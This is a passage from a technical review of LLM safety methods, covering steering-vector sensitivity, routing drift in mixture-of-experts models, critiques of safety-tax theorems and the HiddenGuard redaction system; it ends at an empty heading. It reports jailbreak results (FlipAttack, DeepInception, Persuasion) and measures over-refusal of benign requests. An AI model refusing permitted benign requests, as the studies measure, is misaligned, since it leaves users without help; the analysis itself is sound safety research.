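Even a perfect KL estimate would measure only how different the new states are from the old. The effect on the answer depends on the later layers. To a first approximation, a shift $\Delta$ changes the later layers' output by $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of that output's derivatives with respect to the states. If $J\Delta$ is zero, the output stays about the same, however large the KL divergence.

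*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven this sensitivity is in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The loss was the negative log-probability of a chosen first token, such as "I" for the start of a refusal. They estimated the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, which they call the steering Hessian. Moving the vector a distance $\varepsilon$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2$, plus any linear change.

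The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, ranged from 50 to 3,727 across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. At 3,727, a move along the flattest direction must be about 61 times as long as one along the sharpest to have the same second-order effect. Each ratio is rough because it comes from 12 prompts and 40 approximate eigenvalues. The refusal tests used harmful requests, so they don't show how sensitive refusal is on benign ones.

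Azizi and colleagues then removed the 15 sharpest directions from ordinary steering vectors. These directions typically made up only 1 to 5% of a vector's squared length, so removing them barely changed the vector (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974). Yet the edited vector worked better than the original in all 25 text-generation tests. The removed directions were causing much of the trouble, but a measure of displacement would barely have detected them.

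A shift introduced at one layer can also take effect at a later one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds a steering vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one. The subtraction cancelled the vector's effect unless it was made late in the network, as one would expect if the residual stream carries the vector along and only the last layers turn it into behaviour.

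Other shifts fade before they reach the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The researchers added a harmfulness vector at layer 10 and converted the hidden state at each later layer directly into token scores. The log-probability of a refusal token was 1.7 higher than without steering at layer 10 and 0.6 higher at layer 14, but 1.3 lower at the output.

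Adding the vector again at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, along with 4% of benign ones, although the shift had appeared not to affect its behavior. A test that measures the hidden states only once, before the model starts writing, would have missed this effect.

### States outside the usual region

A large shift may move a state off the manifold, the region where natural states lie, and into a region from which the later layers never received states in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a model of steering that makes the plausible assumption that the later layers decode a state less reliably the further steering pushes it off the manifold.

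Researchers can check whether a particular state is off-manifold without estimating a density. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measures the state's distance to the nearest natural state, or to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. It also checks whether activity in the later layers stays within its normal range, since a state can look ordinary where the intervention happens but cause unusual activity in those layers.

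A common precaution is to rescale each steered state to its original norm. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this and also penalises repetition. The generated text was more fluent with these safeguards on, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of the other safeguards.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, did isolate the norm. They split a state of length $r$ into the part along a unit steering direction $s$ and the part at right angles to it, whose unit direction is $v$, and set the new state to

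$$h' = \beta r\big(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the desired cosine between the new state and the steering direction $s$, not Mei and colleagues' threshold, and $\beta$ scales the norm. If a state of length 5 is at a right angle to $s$, setting $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$ keeps its length at 5 but shrinks its component along the original direction to about 3.6. Plain addition reaches the same angle while keeping that component at 5, but lengthens the state to about 7.

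In tests on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, strong steering that kept the activation norm fixed often damaged fluency and MMLU scores more than adding a vector to reach the same angle. Raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.7$ cut perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the intended effect by at most about 2.5 points. Keeping the original norm therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will preserve performance on benign text, although these tests used vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, not refusal.

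Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for other information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer rescales the state and so gets the same input at either length. A longer state does reduce the relative effect of later layers' outputs when the model adds them to the residual stream, which may help if steering has disturbed those outputs.

### Measurements on benign requests

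Few researchers have measured how benign states move under a safety penalty, as Lu and colleagues did for X-Boundary. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) makes a broader comparison of ordinary safety training, which has no loss on hidden states. It measures the L2 distance between last-token states before and after training, using 400 benign instructions and attacks. Training on refusals with LoRA moved benign states less than training all the weights did, and moved states on attacks more. DPO moved states less than training on refusals did, but improved safety only modestly. The benign instructions were everyday requests from AlpacaEval, so the result is weak evidence about benign neighbours.

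Distance alone also doesn't indicate whether a shift helps or hurts. *TERM* (2026) compared hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B with and without its steering method. With steering, the average state on benign XSTest prompts moved away from the refusal direction, a change still visible at the final layer, while the average state on attack prompts moved towards refusal. Over-refusal fell, so the shift on benign prompts helped benign users, even though it might well count as an unintended impact under Mei and colleagues' first criterion.

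*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measures movement along a safety direction only on harmful prompts, on the grounds that benign prompts don't involve a choice between refusing and complying. But models sometimes refuse benign requests, which is known as over-refusal, so the choice arises on benign prompts too.

### When a small shift changes the expert

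Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. An expert router scores the experts for each token and runs only the $k$ highest-scoring ones. This router differs from the token router in HiddenGuard, which scores tokens for harm. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the two best experts score 2.00 and 1.98. If a shift in the hidden state raises only the lower score by 0.03, the token goes to the other expert.

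A token is safe from this if no score moves by half the gap or more, as *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves. Here, that means every score must move by less than 0.01. In general, if the router computes expert $i$'s score as $b_i\cdot h$, a shift $\Delta$ puts expert $j$ ahead of expert $i$ when

$$(b_j - b_i)\cdot\Delta > (b_i - b_j)\cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is the gap, which differs from token to token, so no single $\delta$ can mark the point at which routing changes for every token. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise points out that the same hidden-state error can be harmless when the gap is large and change which experts are selected near a tie.

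One such flip may do little harm, particularly when it replaces only one of the eight experts the router picks. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a change in router training gave 13.62% of tokens a different top expert but replaced only 7.08% of the experts in the top eight, and benchmark scores improved. Large changes can do much more harm. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) kept the number of active experts at eight but changed how the model chose them. Sampling from the router's probabilities raised perplexity by 310%, and choosing at random raised it by 1,667%.

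Routing drift is much easier to measure than drift in hidden states. The router assigns probabilities to a short list of experts, 64 per layer in the small open model OLMoE, so the KL divergence is a sum of 64 terms. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures drift this way in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Routing on harmful prompts drifted even after fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples, and models with more drift gave more unsafe answers.

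However, the KL divergence can be small even when the highest-scoring expert changes. With two experts, moving the scores from 2.00 and 1.98 to 2.00 and 2.01 puts the second expert ahead, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0001.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured drift after two kinds of safety tuning, ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and their own method, RASA. RASA trains only the experts that successful attacks activate unusually often, then trains the router to route attacks like the plain harmful requests that the model already refuses. To see how much of the safety depended on routing, they also forced each tuned OLMoE to use the original model's routing while it read the prompt. The last two columns give the share of harmless responses to attacks before and after this change.

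| Attack | Drift (KL), all weights | Drift (KL), RASA | Harmless responses, all weights | Harmless responses, RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.0327 | 0.0063 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.0538 | 0.0061 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.0217 | 0.0040 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had made the model safer largely by sending attacks to different experts. It also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.17 to between 0.72 and 1.00, compared with 0.12 to 0.24 under RASA. This increase can't be attributed to routing alone, because ordinary fine-tuning changed every weight and also severely damaged the model's ability in mathematics.

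Liang and colleagues argue that the routing of benign requests also drifts, towards experts that training has made more likely to produce refusals. They cite one OLMoE test in which over-refusal rose by 0.12 when they left out the router training. In the five other tests on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the change ranged from −0.02 to +0.10, so the effect is small on average. They report drift only for attack prompts. Running the same calculation on XSTest would test their explanation directly and take little compute.

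### What intervening cost in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 128 experts in most layers and six active per token. Kompella and Mahajan traced its refusals mainly to the last layer, where the experts push towards refusing and attention pushes against refusing. They then strengthened or weakened these parts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, on which the original model scores about 15. The middle column gives the share of previously answered harmful requests that the model now refused.

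| Intervention | New refusals | Perplexity compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 0.54 | 1.09× |
| Quarter the last layer's attention output | 0.37 | 1.92× |
| Double the last layer's expert output | 0.50 (6 prompts, degraded text) | 2.16× |
| Triple the last layer's shared expert, which runs for every token | 0.00 | 23.7× |
| Edit eight selected attention heads | 0.03 | 1.01× |

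Stronger interventions did not reliably produce more refusals. Quartering the attention output reduced fluency far more than halving it and produced fewer refusals, and tripling the shared expert made the model generate only repeated formatting markers. Kompella and Mahajan attribute such damage to late states leaving their normal range, which fits the off-manifold account, but they did not measure how far the states had moved.

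Halving the attention output, the effective option that raised perplexity least, made the model refuse only 1 of 35 benign requests. That is encouraging, but with so few requests the true refusal rate could still be above 10%. Steering at layer 10 caused more new refusals, but its effect on perplexity is unknown.

The effects on perplexity were similar in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where weakening the opposing attention left perplexity unchanged and amplifying the experts raised it by 20%. Amplification had less effect on refusals in this model. It raised the refusal rate by at most 24 points, to 59%, and stronger settings made the model's text incoherent.

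## Is some loss on benign requests unavoidable?

Nobody has proved that safety interventions in general must reduce performance on benign requests. Some loss is certain when harmless and harmful users send exactly the same text, because nothing in the input distinguishes them. In other cases, the loss depends on the method. A weak penalty causes very little loss on average, though the loss on individual requests can be far larger, and a suitable constraint can in principle eliminate it.

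### HiddenGuard's Theorem 1

Mei and colleagues claim to have proved that training a model to minimise a safety loss function must, "under reasonable assumptions", make its answer to at least one benign input less useful (Theorem 1). The theorem is about training on outputs, but a similar argument would apply to penalties on hidden states, because they have the same general form as the loss function in the proof.

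The theorem minimises the safety loss alone, while the proof minimises the benign loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss. It has four steps:

1. Assume that for some benign input $x_b$, the gradients of the two losses conflict: $\nabla L_{\text{benign}}(x_b)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(x_b) < 0$.
2. At the optimum $\theta^*$, the gradient of the combined average loss is zero.
3. Apply this condition to $x_b$ alone: $\nabla L_{\text{benign}}(x_b) + \lambda\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(x_b) = 0$.
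4. Take the dot product with $\nabla L_{\text{benign}}(x_b)$, which gives $\|\nabla L_{\text{benign}}(x_b)\|^2 = -\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(x_b)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{benign}}(x_b) > 0$, and conclude that the loss on $x_b$ is higher at $\theta^*$ than in the original model.

Mei and colleagues first assume that making the model safer hurts performance on some benign input, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. They also assume that the model has enough capacity to approximate the functions they want. Such a model could refuse every harmful request and answer every benign one as before, so safety and performance on benign requests need not conflict.

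The third step is wrong because an average gradient can be zero even when the gradients for individual inputs are not. For example, two benign inputs with gradients of −2 and 2 have an average gradient of zero.

The last step doesn't follow either. A nonzero gradient at $\theta^*$ means that some small change to the weights would lower the loss on $x_b$, but it gives no information about the original model. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $x$, one benign input with loss $x^2$, a safety loss of $x$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The combined loss is lowest at $x = -0.05$. There the benign gradient is −0.1 and the safety gradient is 1, so they conflict, and the equation in step 3 holds. But if the original model had $x = 2$, training cut the benign loss from 4 to 0.0025.

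The theorem becomes valid if we assume that the original model has the lowest possible average benign loss and that no other setting of the weights matches it. Any change to the weights then raises the average, so the loss must rise on at least one benign input. This doesn't show how large the increase is.

Other claims that the loss is inevitable are barely better supported. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) simply includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states as a theorem that the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposite directions, but its proof sketch mostly restates the theorem in words.

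### How much a weak penalty costs

The size of the loss is easy to estimate when $\lambda$ is small. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $B$ the average benign loss and $S$ the safety loss. Suppose $\theta_0$ is a minimum of $B$, so the gradient of $B$ is zero there. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $B$, which measures its curvature, and let $g$ be the gradient of $S$. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

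$$B(\theta_0+\delta) \approx B(\theta_0) + \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad S(\theta_0+\delta) \approx S(\theta_0) + g^\top\delta.$$

Training minimises $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta + \lambda g^\top\delta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $H\delta = -\lambda g$, so $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1}g$. Substituting this back gives

$$\text{average benign cost} \approx \tfrac12\lambda^2\, g^\top H^{-1}g, \qquad \text{safety gain} \approx \lambda\, g^\top H^{-1}g.$$

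Halving $\lambda$ halves the safety gain but cuts the loss on benign requests to a quarter, so a small gain in safety causes very little loss on average.

Single requests are another matter. If the loss on benign input $i$ has gradient $b_i$ at $\theta_0$, it changes by about

$$b_i^\top\delta = -\lambda\, b_i^\top H^{-1}g,$$

which is proportional to $\lambda$, not $\lambda^2$. The gradients $b_i$ average to zero, so these changes cancel out in the average, with some requests gaining roughly what others lose.

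Suppose a model with one weight, $x$, has two benign inputs, with losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$, and a safety loss of $x$. The average benign loss is $x^2 + 1$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. If training minimizes the average benign loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss, then $\lambda = 0.1$ moves $x$ to −0.05. The average benign loss rises by 0.0025, but the loss on the first input rises by 0.1025 while the loss on the second falls by 0.0975. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the average increase is a hundred times smaller, but the increase on the first input is only about ten times smaller.

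A model's benchmark averages could stay flat in this way while it refuses more benign neighbours. The effect on neighbours can be worse than in the example, because the gradients average to zero only over the benign training data. If that data contains no benign neighbours, the changes in their losses need not cancel out, and the model can get worse on all of them.

The calculation leaves out several other features of real training:

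- **The starting point.** A chat model is rarely at the minimum of its users' benign loss, so safety training can also improve benign answers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the measured capability cost is sometimes negative, and HARC lowered over-refusal in three of its four comparisons.
- **The form of the retain loss.** The original model is always at the minimum of a retain loss, because that loss compares it with itself. RMU squares the distance, which fits the calculation. RR uses the plain distance, which has a sharp corner at zero, so even the average cost grows in proportion to the movement.
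- **The size of $\lambda$.** RR's first training step on Llama-3-8B weights rerouting more than 300 times as heavily as retention, so the approximation for small $\lambda$ may not hold.
- **Thresholds.** The calculation treats losses as smooth, but a user sees either an answer or a refusal. A tiny shift can change the outcome for a request that the model was already close to refusing.

### Steering with linear gains and quadratic costs

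Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive similar rates for steering. They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question. They make three assumptions:

- Steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the final hidden state by a vector of length $k\alpha$.
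- When the query concerns the steered behaviour, this change raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least $\Delta$ per unit of length.
- When the query is unrelated, the change shifts the scores of the most likely tokens at random.

If $A_0$ is the alignment score without steering, the first two assumptions give

$$A(\alpha) \ge \tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\Delta k\alpha + \operatorname{arctanh}A_0\big).$$

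(The printed theorem omits the ½, but the proof includes it.) The tanh curve is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1. If $\Delta k$ is 1 and the model starts with a score of −0.5, a strength of 2.5 guarantees a score of at least 0.60.

On unrelated questions, random shifts in answer scores partly cancel. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. Because the model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, the first wrong answer gains more than the second loses, and the correct answer falls to 0.47. Doubling both shifts lowers it to 0.39, about three and a half times the loss. If both wrong answers' scores had moved in the same direction, the correct answer's probability would have changed roughly linearly and could have risen. As with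 a weak penalty, the quadratic rate describes the average, not every question.

Wolf and colleagues' bound on helpfulness is

$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a(1-\epsilon)\big(1+\tfrac12c^2\alpha^2\big)}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, $c$ sets how fast the bound falls, and $\epsilon$ is the total probability of all tokens outside the most likely few, about 0.1 if those few are the top ten. The factor $a$ measures how loose the bound is, and Wolf and colleagues find that $a$ is at most 0.5.

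This looseness matters because the bound proves a loss only if it is below $P_0$, which requires $a(1-\epsilon)(1+\tfrac12c^2\alpha^2) > 1$. Wolf and colleagues' fits put $c$ between 0.33 and 0.66, so even with $a$ at 0.5, the steering strength $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold between 2.4 and 4.7. In their experiments, a strength of 2.5 already turned the alignment score from negative to positive. Over most of the useful range of strengths, the theorem therefore does not rule out steering without any loss, and the evidence for a loss comes from the experiments.

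One study steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones, and also tested Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment followed a tanh curve as steering strength changed, levelling off at the extremes. With the same vectors, the probability of the correct answer on three MMLU subjects was highest near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. The loss was still moderate at a strength of 2.5, but with very strong steering the model was only guessing. Llama 2 13B chat's performance on HumanEval, a coding test, also peaked near zero strength.

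The experiments support the shape of the theory's curves more than its numbers. Wolf and colleagues got values of 0.5 to 3 for the slope of the alignment curve when they fitted it to the data, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it directly from hidden states.

The third assumption does not cover benign requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about storing bleach safely is related to a refusal vector, so the vector probably raises the scores of refusal tokens on that question just as it does on a harmful one. If so, refusals of these benign requests also rise linearly with steering strength, and weak steering loses much of its advantage. Wolf and colleagues did not test such requests.

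### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes the cost with angles. Safety is a direction $v$ in hidden-state space, each capability is another direction, and the intervention is a single shift of length at most $R$. The tax rate $\tau$ is the share of $v$'s squared length that lies in the space spanned by the capabilities. If no capability may change, the largest possible safety gain is

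$$R\sqrt{1-\tau}.$$

For example, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8) and let the only capability lie along the first axis. Then $\tau$ is 0.36, and a shift along the second axis achieves 80% of the maximum safety gain without affecting the capability.

A high tax rate doesn't always mean a loss. With one capability at an angle $\varphi$ to safety, the best safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in capability $\Delta_C$ is

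$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi\sqrt{R^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

When the angle is zero, the formula gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together, yet Young calls the trade-off unavoidable in this case. The two fully conflict only at 180 degrees. $\tau$ depends on the squared cosine, so it equals 1 at both angles.

Answering benign requests that resemble harmful ones can also count as a capability, and its direction probably points largely away from refusal. If the cosine between the two directions is −0.9, $\tau$ is 0.81 and only 44% of the maximum safety gain is possible without reducing that capability.

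Larger models may reduce some of the loss on benign requests. Young splits the tax rate into a fixed part, which comes from real relationships in the data, and an accidental part of about $m'/d$, for $m'$ unrelated capabilities in $d$ dimensions. With 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the accidental part is only 0.024. However, the overlap between refusing harmful requests and refusing nearby benign ones probably belongs to the fixed part, because the requests really are similar.

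### When the cost can be zero

Young's limit applies to interventions that shift every prompt in the same way, as plain steering does at the layer where it acts. A method can avoid the limit if its effect depends on the prompt, as AlphaSteer's does. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) applies the same null-space condition to training. The method projects each safety gradient so that the update $\Delta$ to a layer's weights satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, where the columns of $K$ are the layer's inputs on benign text. The layer's outputs on that text then stay the same, however large the update is.

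This fits the earlier calculation. If the benign loss is flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse, and the model can become safer by moving in that direction without increasing the benign loss. In the example with two benign inputs, add a second weight $y$ that affects neither of them, and let the safety loss be $x + y$. Lowering $y$ by 0.05 gives the same safety gain as before and leaves the loss on both benign inputs unchanged.

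Niu et al. report better safety than existing methods with no loss of accuracy on mathematics, code and instruction following. However, few requests of these kinds resemble harmful ones.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a looser constraint. They compute the gradient of the loss on several small sets of general data and remove from each safety gradient the part that lies in the space these gradients span. With an orthonormal basis $U$ for that space, the new gradient is

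$$\tilde g = g - UU^\top g.$$

In the example, the two benign inputs have gradients of −2 and 2 along $x$. If each is its own reference set, the projection removes the $x$ part of the safety gradient and training changes only $y$. If they share one reference set, their gradients average to zero, so the projection removes nothing and performance on the first input can drop as much as before. Sun and colleagues use one gradient per dataset, so performance on individual requests within a dataset can still get worse.

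In their tests, the projection raised the average improvement across a mix of safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They claim only that the method preserves general ability to first order, for small steps. *OrthAlign* (2025), which uses a related projection to protect safety, also limits the damage only while the curvature and the steps are small.

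### Where the constraint fails

The exact condition $\Delta K = 0$ can also block the safety intervention. If a harmful state is a linear combination of benign ones, $h = Kw$, then $\Delta h = \Delta Kw = 0$, so the update can't affect it. This is why the condition ruled out steering in the two-number example, even though a simple cut-off separates its harmful and harmless states perfectly. Relaxing the condition, as AlphaSteer does, may bring back some loss on benign requests.

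*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports strong overlap between safety and general ability in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment or safety training. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing these directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

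This is good evidence against a separate "safety subspace" made up of the largest weight changes, but weaker evidence against the null-space methods, which look for directions that benign inputs hardly use.

Constraints also tend to reduce side effects without removing them. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a constrained steering method that kept over 95% of the intended effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and cut the loss of general ability to under 10%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, which projects fine-tuning updates to protect safety. It made Llama models safer but consistently less capable, and it made one Qwen model both less safe and less accurate.

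### When two users send the same text

A model with enough capacity needs no linear separation at all. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a model trained on a useful task with a safety loss weighted by $\lambda$. They prove that the extra loss on the task is at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both datasets}} D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big),$$

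where $D(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the safety data, and the KL term measures how far the two datasets' desired answers to it differ. If 1% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, with a divergence of 2 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the extra loss is at most 0.01. If the datasets share no prompts, it is zero. Despite the paper's title, an upper limit like this can't show that any loss is unavoidable.

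The proof requires a single set of weights that gives the desired answers on both datasets. A model with such weights could treat two requests differently even if they differed by one word. Real models must also generalise from limited data, so safety training can worsen answers to a benign request that resembles a harmful one, even when its exact text never appears in the safety data. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with general instructions in place of safety data and found a smaller task loss for code than for other general instructions. The datasets probably share few exact prompts, so the difference is more likely to come from similar prompts than from identical ones.

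More model capacity can't separate benign requests from harmful ones when the prompts are identical. For example, a shopkeeper and a thief can both ask which shoplifting methods are hardest to spot. If 95 of every 100 people who ask are shopkeepers and the rest are thieves, refusing to answer denies the 95 shopkeepers help in order to stop 5 thieves, while answering helps the thieves too. A developer can avoid this choice only by finding out more about who is asking.

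## Why might one module fail to classify both whole texts and single tokens?

HiddenGuard uses one module, the activator, to decide whether a whole text calls for moderation and another, the token router, to score each token for harm. Mei and colleagues argue that a single module could not do both jobs well. Their theoretical case is weak, and several later systems have trained one model on both jobs with little or no loss of performance. Two modules can still be useful because the activator can prevent many of the router's false alarms.

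### Two objectives for one module

Let $\phi$ be the module, $h(s)$ and $h(t)$ the hidden states for a text $s$ and a token $t$, and $Y_s$ and $Y_t$ the correct labels. Mei and colleagues want the module to achieve

$$\max I\big(\phi(h(s));\,Y_s\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max I\big(\phi(h(t));\,Y_t\big).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They state that the two objectives conflict, but give no proof or experiment.

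A module can lose information but can't create any, so its output can't contain more information about the class of a text or a token than the hidden state does. A module that passed on the hidden state unchanged would keep all the information relevant to both tasks. The objectives conflict only if the module has too little capacity to keep both kinds of information.

Suppose a hidden state contains two unrelated yes-or-no facts, whether the text has a harmful purpose and whether the current word names a dangerous substance. A module with one yes-or-no output can convey either fact in full, but it needs a second output to convey both. Real modules take in thousands of numbers, easily enough to represent two labels, although a very small module might have too few weights to compute them.

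Training can also create a conflict, because the two losses may pull shared weights in different directions. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the text-level and token-level losses. A small step of size $\eta$ against their sum changes the text-level loss by about

$$-\eta\big(\|g_s\|^2 + g_s\cdot g_t\big).$$

The text-level loss rises only if $g_s\cdot g_t$ is below $-\|g_s\|^2$. If $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_t = (-0.5, 1)$, the gradients partly oppose each other, but the step still lowers the text-level loss by $0.5\eta$ and the token-level loss by $0.75\eta$. If $g_t$ is $(-2, 1)$, the text-level loss rises by $\eta$ while the token-level loss falls by $3\eta$. A developer could often prevent this rise by giving the token-level loss less weight.

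The labels are also related, since a text is usually harmful because some of its tokens are. So features that help with one task should often help with the other.

### Can token scores add up to a judgement of the whole?

Mei and colleagues also claim that no function $g$ can combine the token scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of a sentence into the correct probability that the sentence is harmful. This is partly true when each score comes from a context-free embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token appears.

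Suppose a filter flags a text if any token scores above 0.5. "Kill the process" is an ordinary request in computing, so "kill" must score below 0.5. "Thank the guard" is harmless, so "guard" must too. The filter then misses "kill the guard".

The "no function" claim holds for simple rules such as taking the highest score, but it is too strong in general, even for these three phrases. If "kill" and "guard" each score 0.4 and the other words each score 0.1, the phrases add up to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.7 on the sum classifies all three correctly. If every item in the vocabulary had a different score, a complicated enough function could recover the entire text from the scores.

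For hidden states it fails more plainly, because attention has already brought in the earlier words. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters that relies on this. It puts a single linear layer on the last layer's hidden state $h_t$ at each token of a response:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Since $h_t$ depends on the prompt and on the response up to token $t$, one pass through the model is enough to classify every prefix of the response. The last token's score applies to the whole text, so the function $g$ can simply return $r_K$.

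A word's hidden state doesn't reflect the words that come after it, though. If the same words come before "kill" in two texts, its hidden state is the same in both, whether the next words are "the process" or "the guard". No module that reads only this state can label the word correctly in both cases. It would have to read later words before labeling "kill", and splitting the work between two modules doesn't remove that need.

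### How HiddenGuard works

Mei and colleagues tested HiddenGuard on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each new token, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The language model chooses the token as usual, and HiddenGuard reads the hidden states at layer 30 of 32.
2. The activator computes a signal for the text so far, $s(x) = \sigma\big(v^\top BA\,h(x)\big)$. $B$ and $A$ are thin LoRA matrices of rank 64, $v$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
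3. The token router, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, gives the token a harm score $r_j$.
4. If $s$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and $r_j$ is above a threshold $\xi$, the user sees a redaction mark instead of the token.
5. The original token goes into the model's context either way, so the model keeps writing as if nothing had been hidden.

The modules differ greatly in size. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the activator has about half a million weights, while a standard transformer layer with the router's settings has about 71 million.

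The harmful texts come from the circuit-breaker dataset of Zou and colleagues. GPT-4o marked the harmful passages, and further processing turned the marks into token labels. Of the 4,993 texts, 3,994 went into training and 999 into testing. An equal number of benign training texts came from UltraChat, XSTest and a set of preferred chatbot answers.

The activator's training adapts the two losses of RR and adds an ordinary classification loss for $v$. The router uses focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens it already classifies well:

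$$L = -\frac1N\sum_j (1-q_j)^\gamma\log q_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability that the router gives to the correct label of token $j$. If $p_j$ is the predicted probability of harm, $q_j$ equals $p_j$ for a harmful token and $1-p_j$ for a benign one. For a benign token with $\gamma = 2$, the loss is 0.001 instead of the usual 0.105 if $p_j$ is 0.1, and 1.87 instead of 2.30 if $p_j$ is 0.9. The loss on a confident mistake is therefore about 1,770 times the loss on an easy token, up from 22 times, which keeps the many easy tokens from dominating training.

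The formulas, the text and the pseudocode disagree on several points:

- **The activator's matrices.** The text keeps $BA$ separate from the model's weights, but the training pseudocode adds it to them. The inference pseudocode lists $B$ and $A$ among its inputs, but its steps apply $v$ directly to the hidden state and never use them.
- **The rerouting loss.** The main formula compares a harmful state with the activator's output on a benign one. The pseudocode, as printed, compares a harmful state with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. A later proof compares the state with the activator's output on that same state, which is probably the intended version.
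- **The router's view.** The text gives the router a window of tokens on both sides of the current one, but the pseudocode gives it only the current token.
- **The combined score.** One equation multiplies the router's score by the activator's signal, but the decision rule uses the router's score alone.
- **The probability in the focal loss.** The formula for $p_j$ applies $\sigma$ to a score that has already been through $\sigma$. Taken literally, this confines $p_j$ to between 0.50 and 0.73.

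The most important detail for the argument is which tokens the router takes as input. If it takes tokens on both sides of the current one, it could tell the two uses of "kill" apart, but the text on the user's screen would have to lag behind the model. If it takes only the current token, it can't tell them apart, as described above. Only the released code could show which version produced the results.

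### Why a gate reduces false alarms

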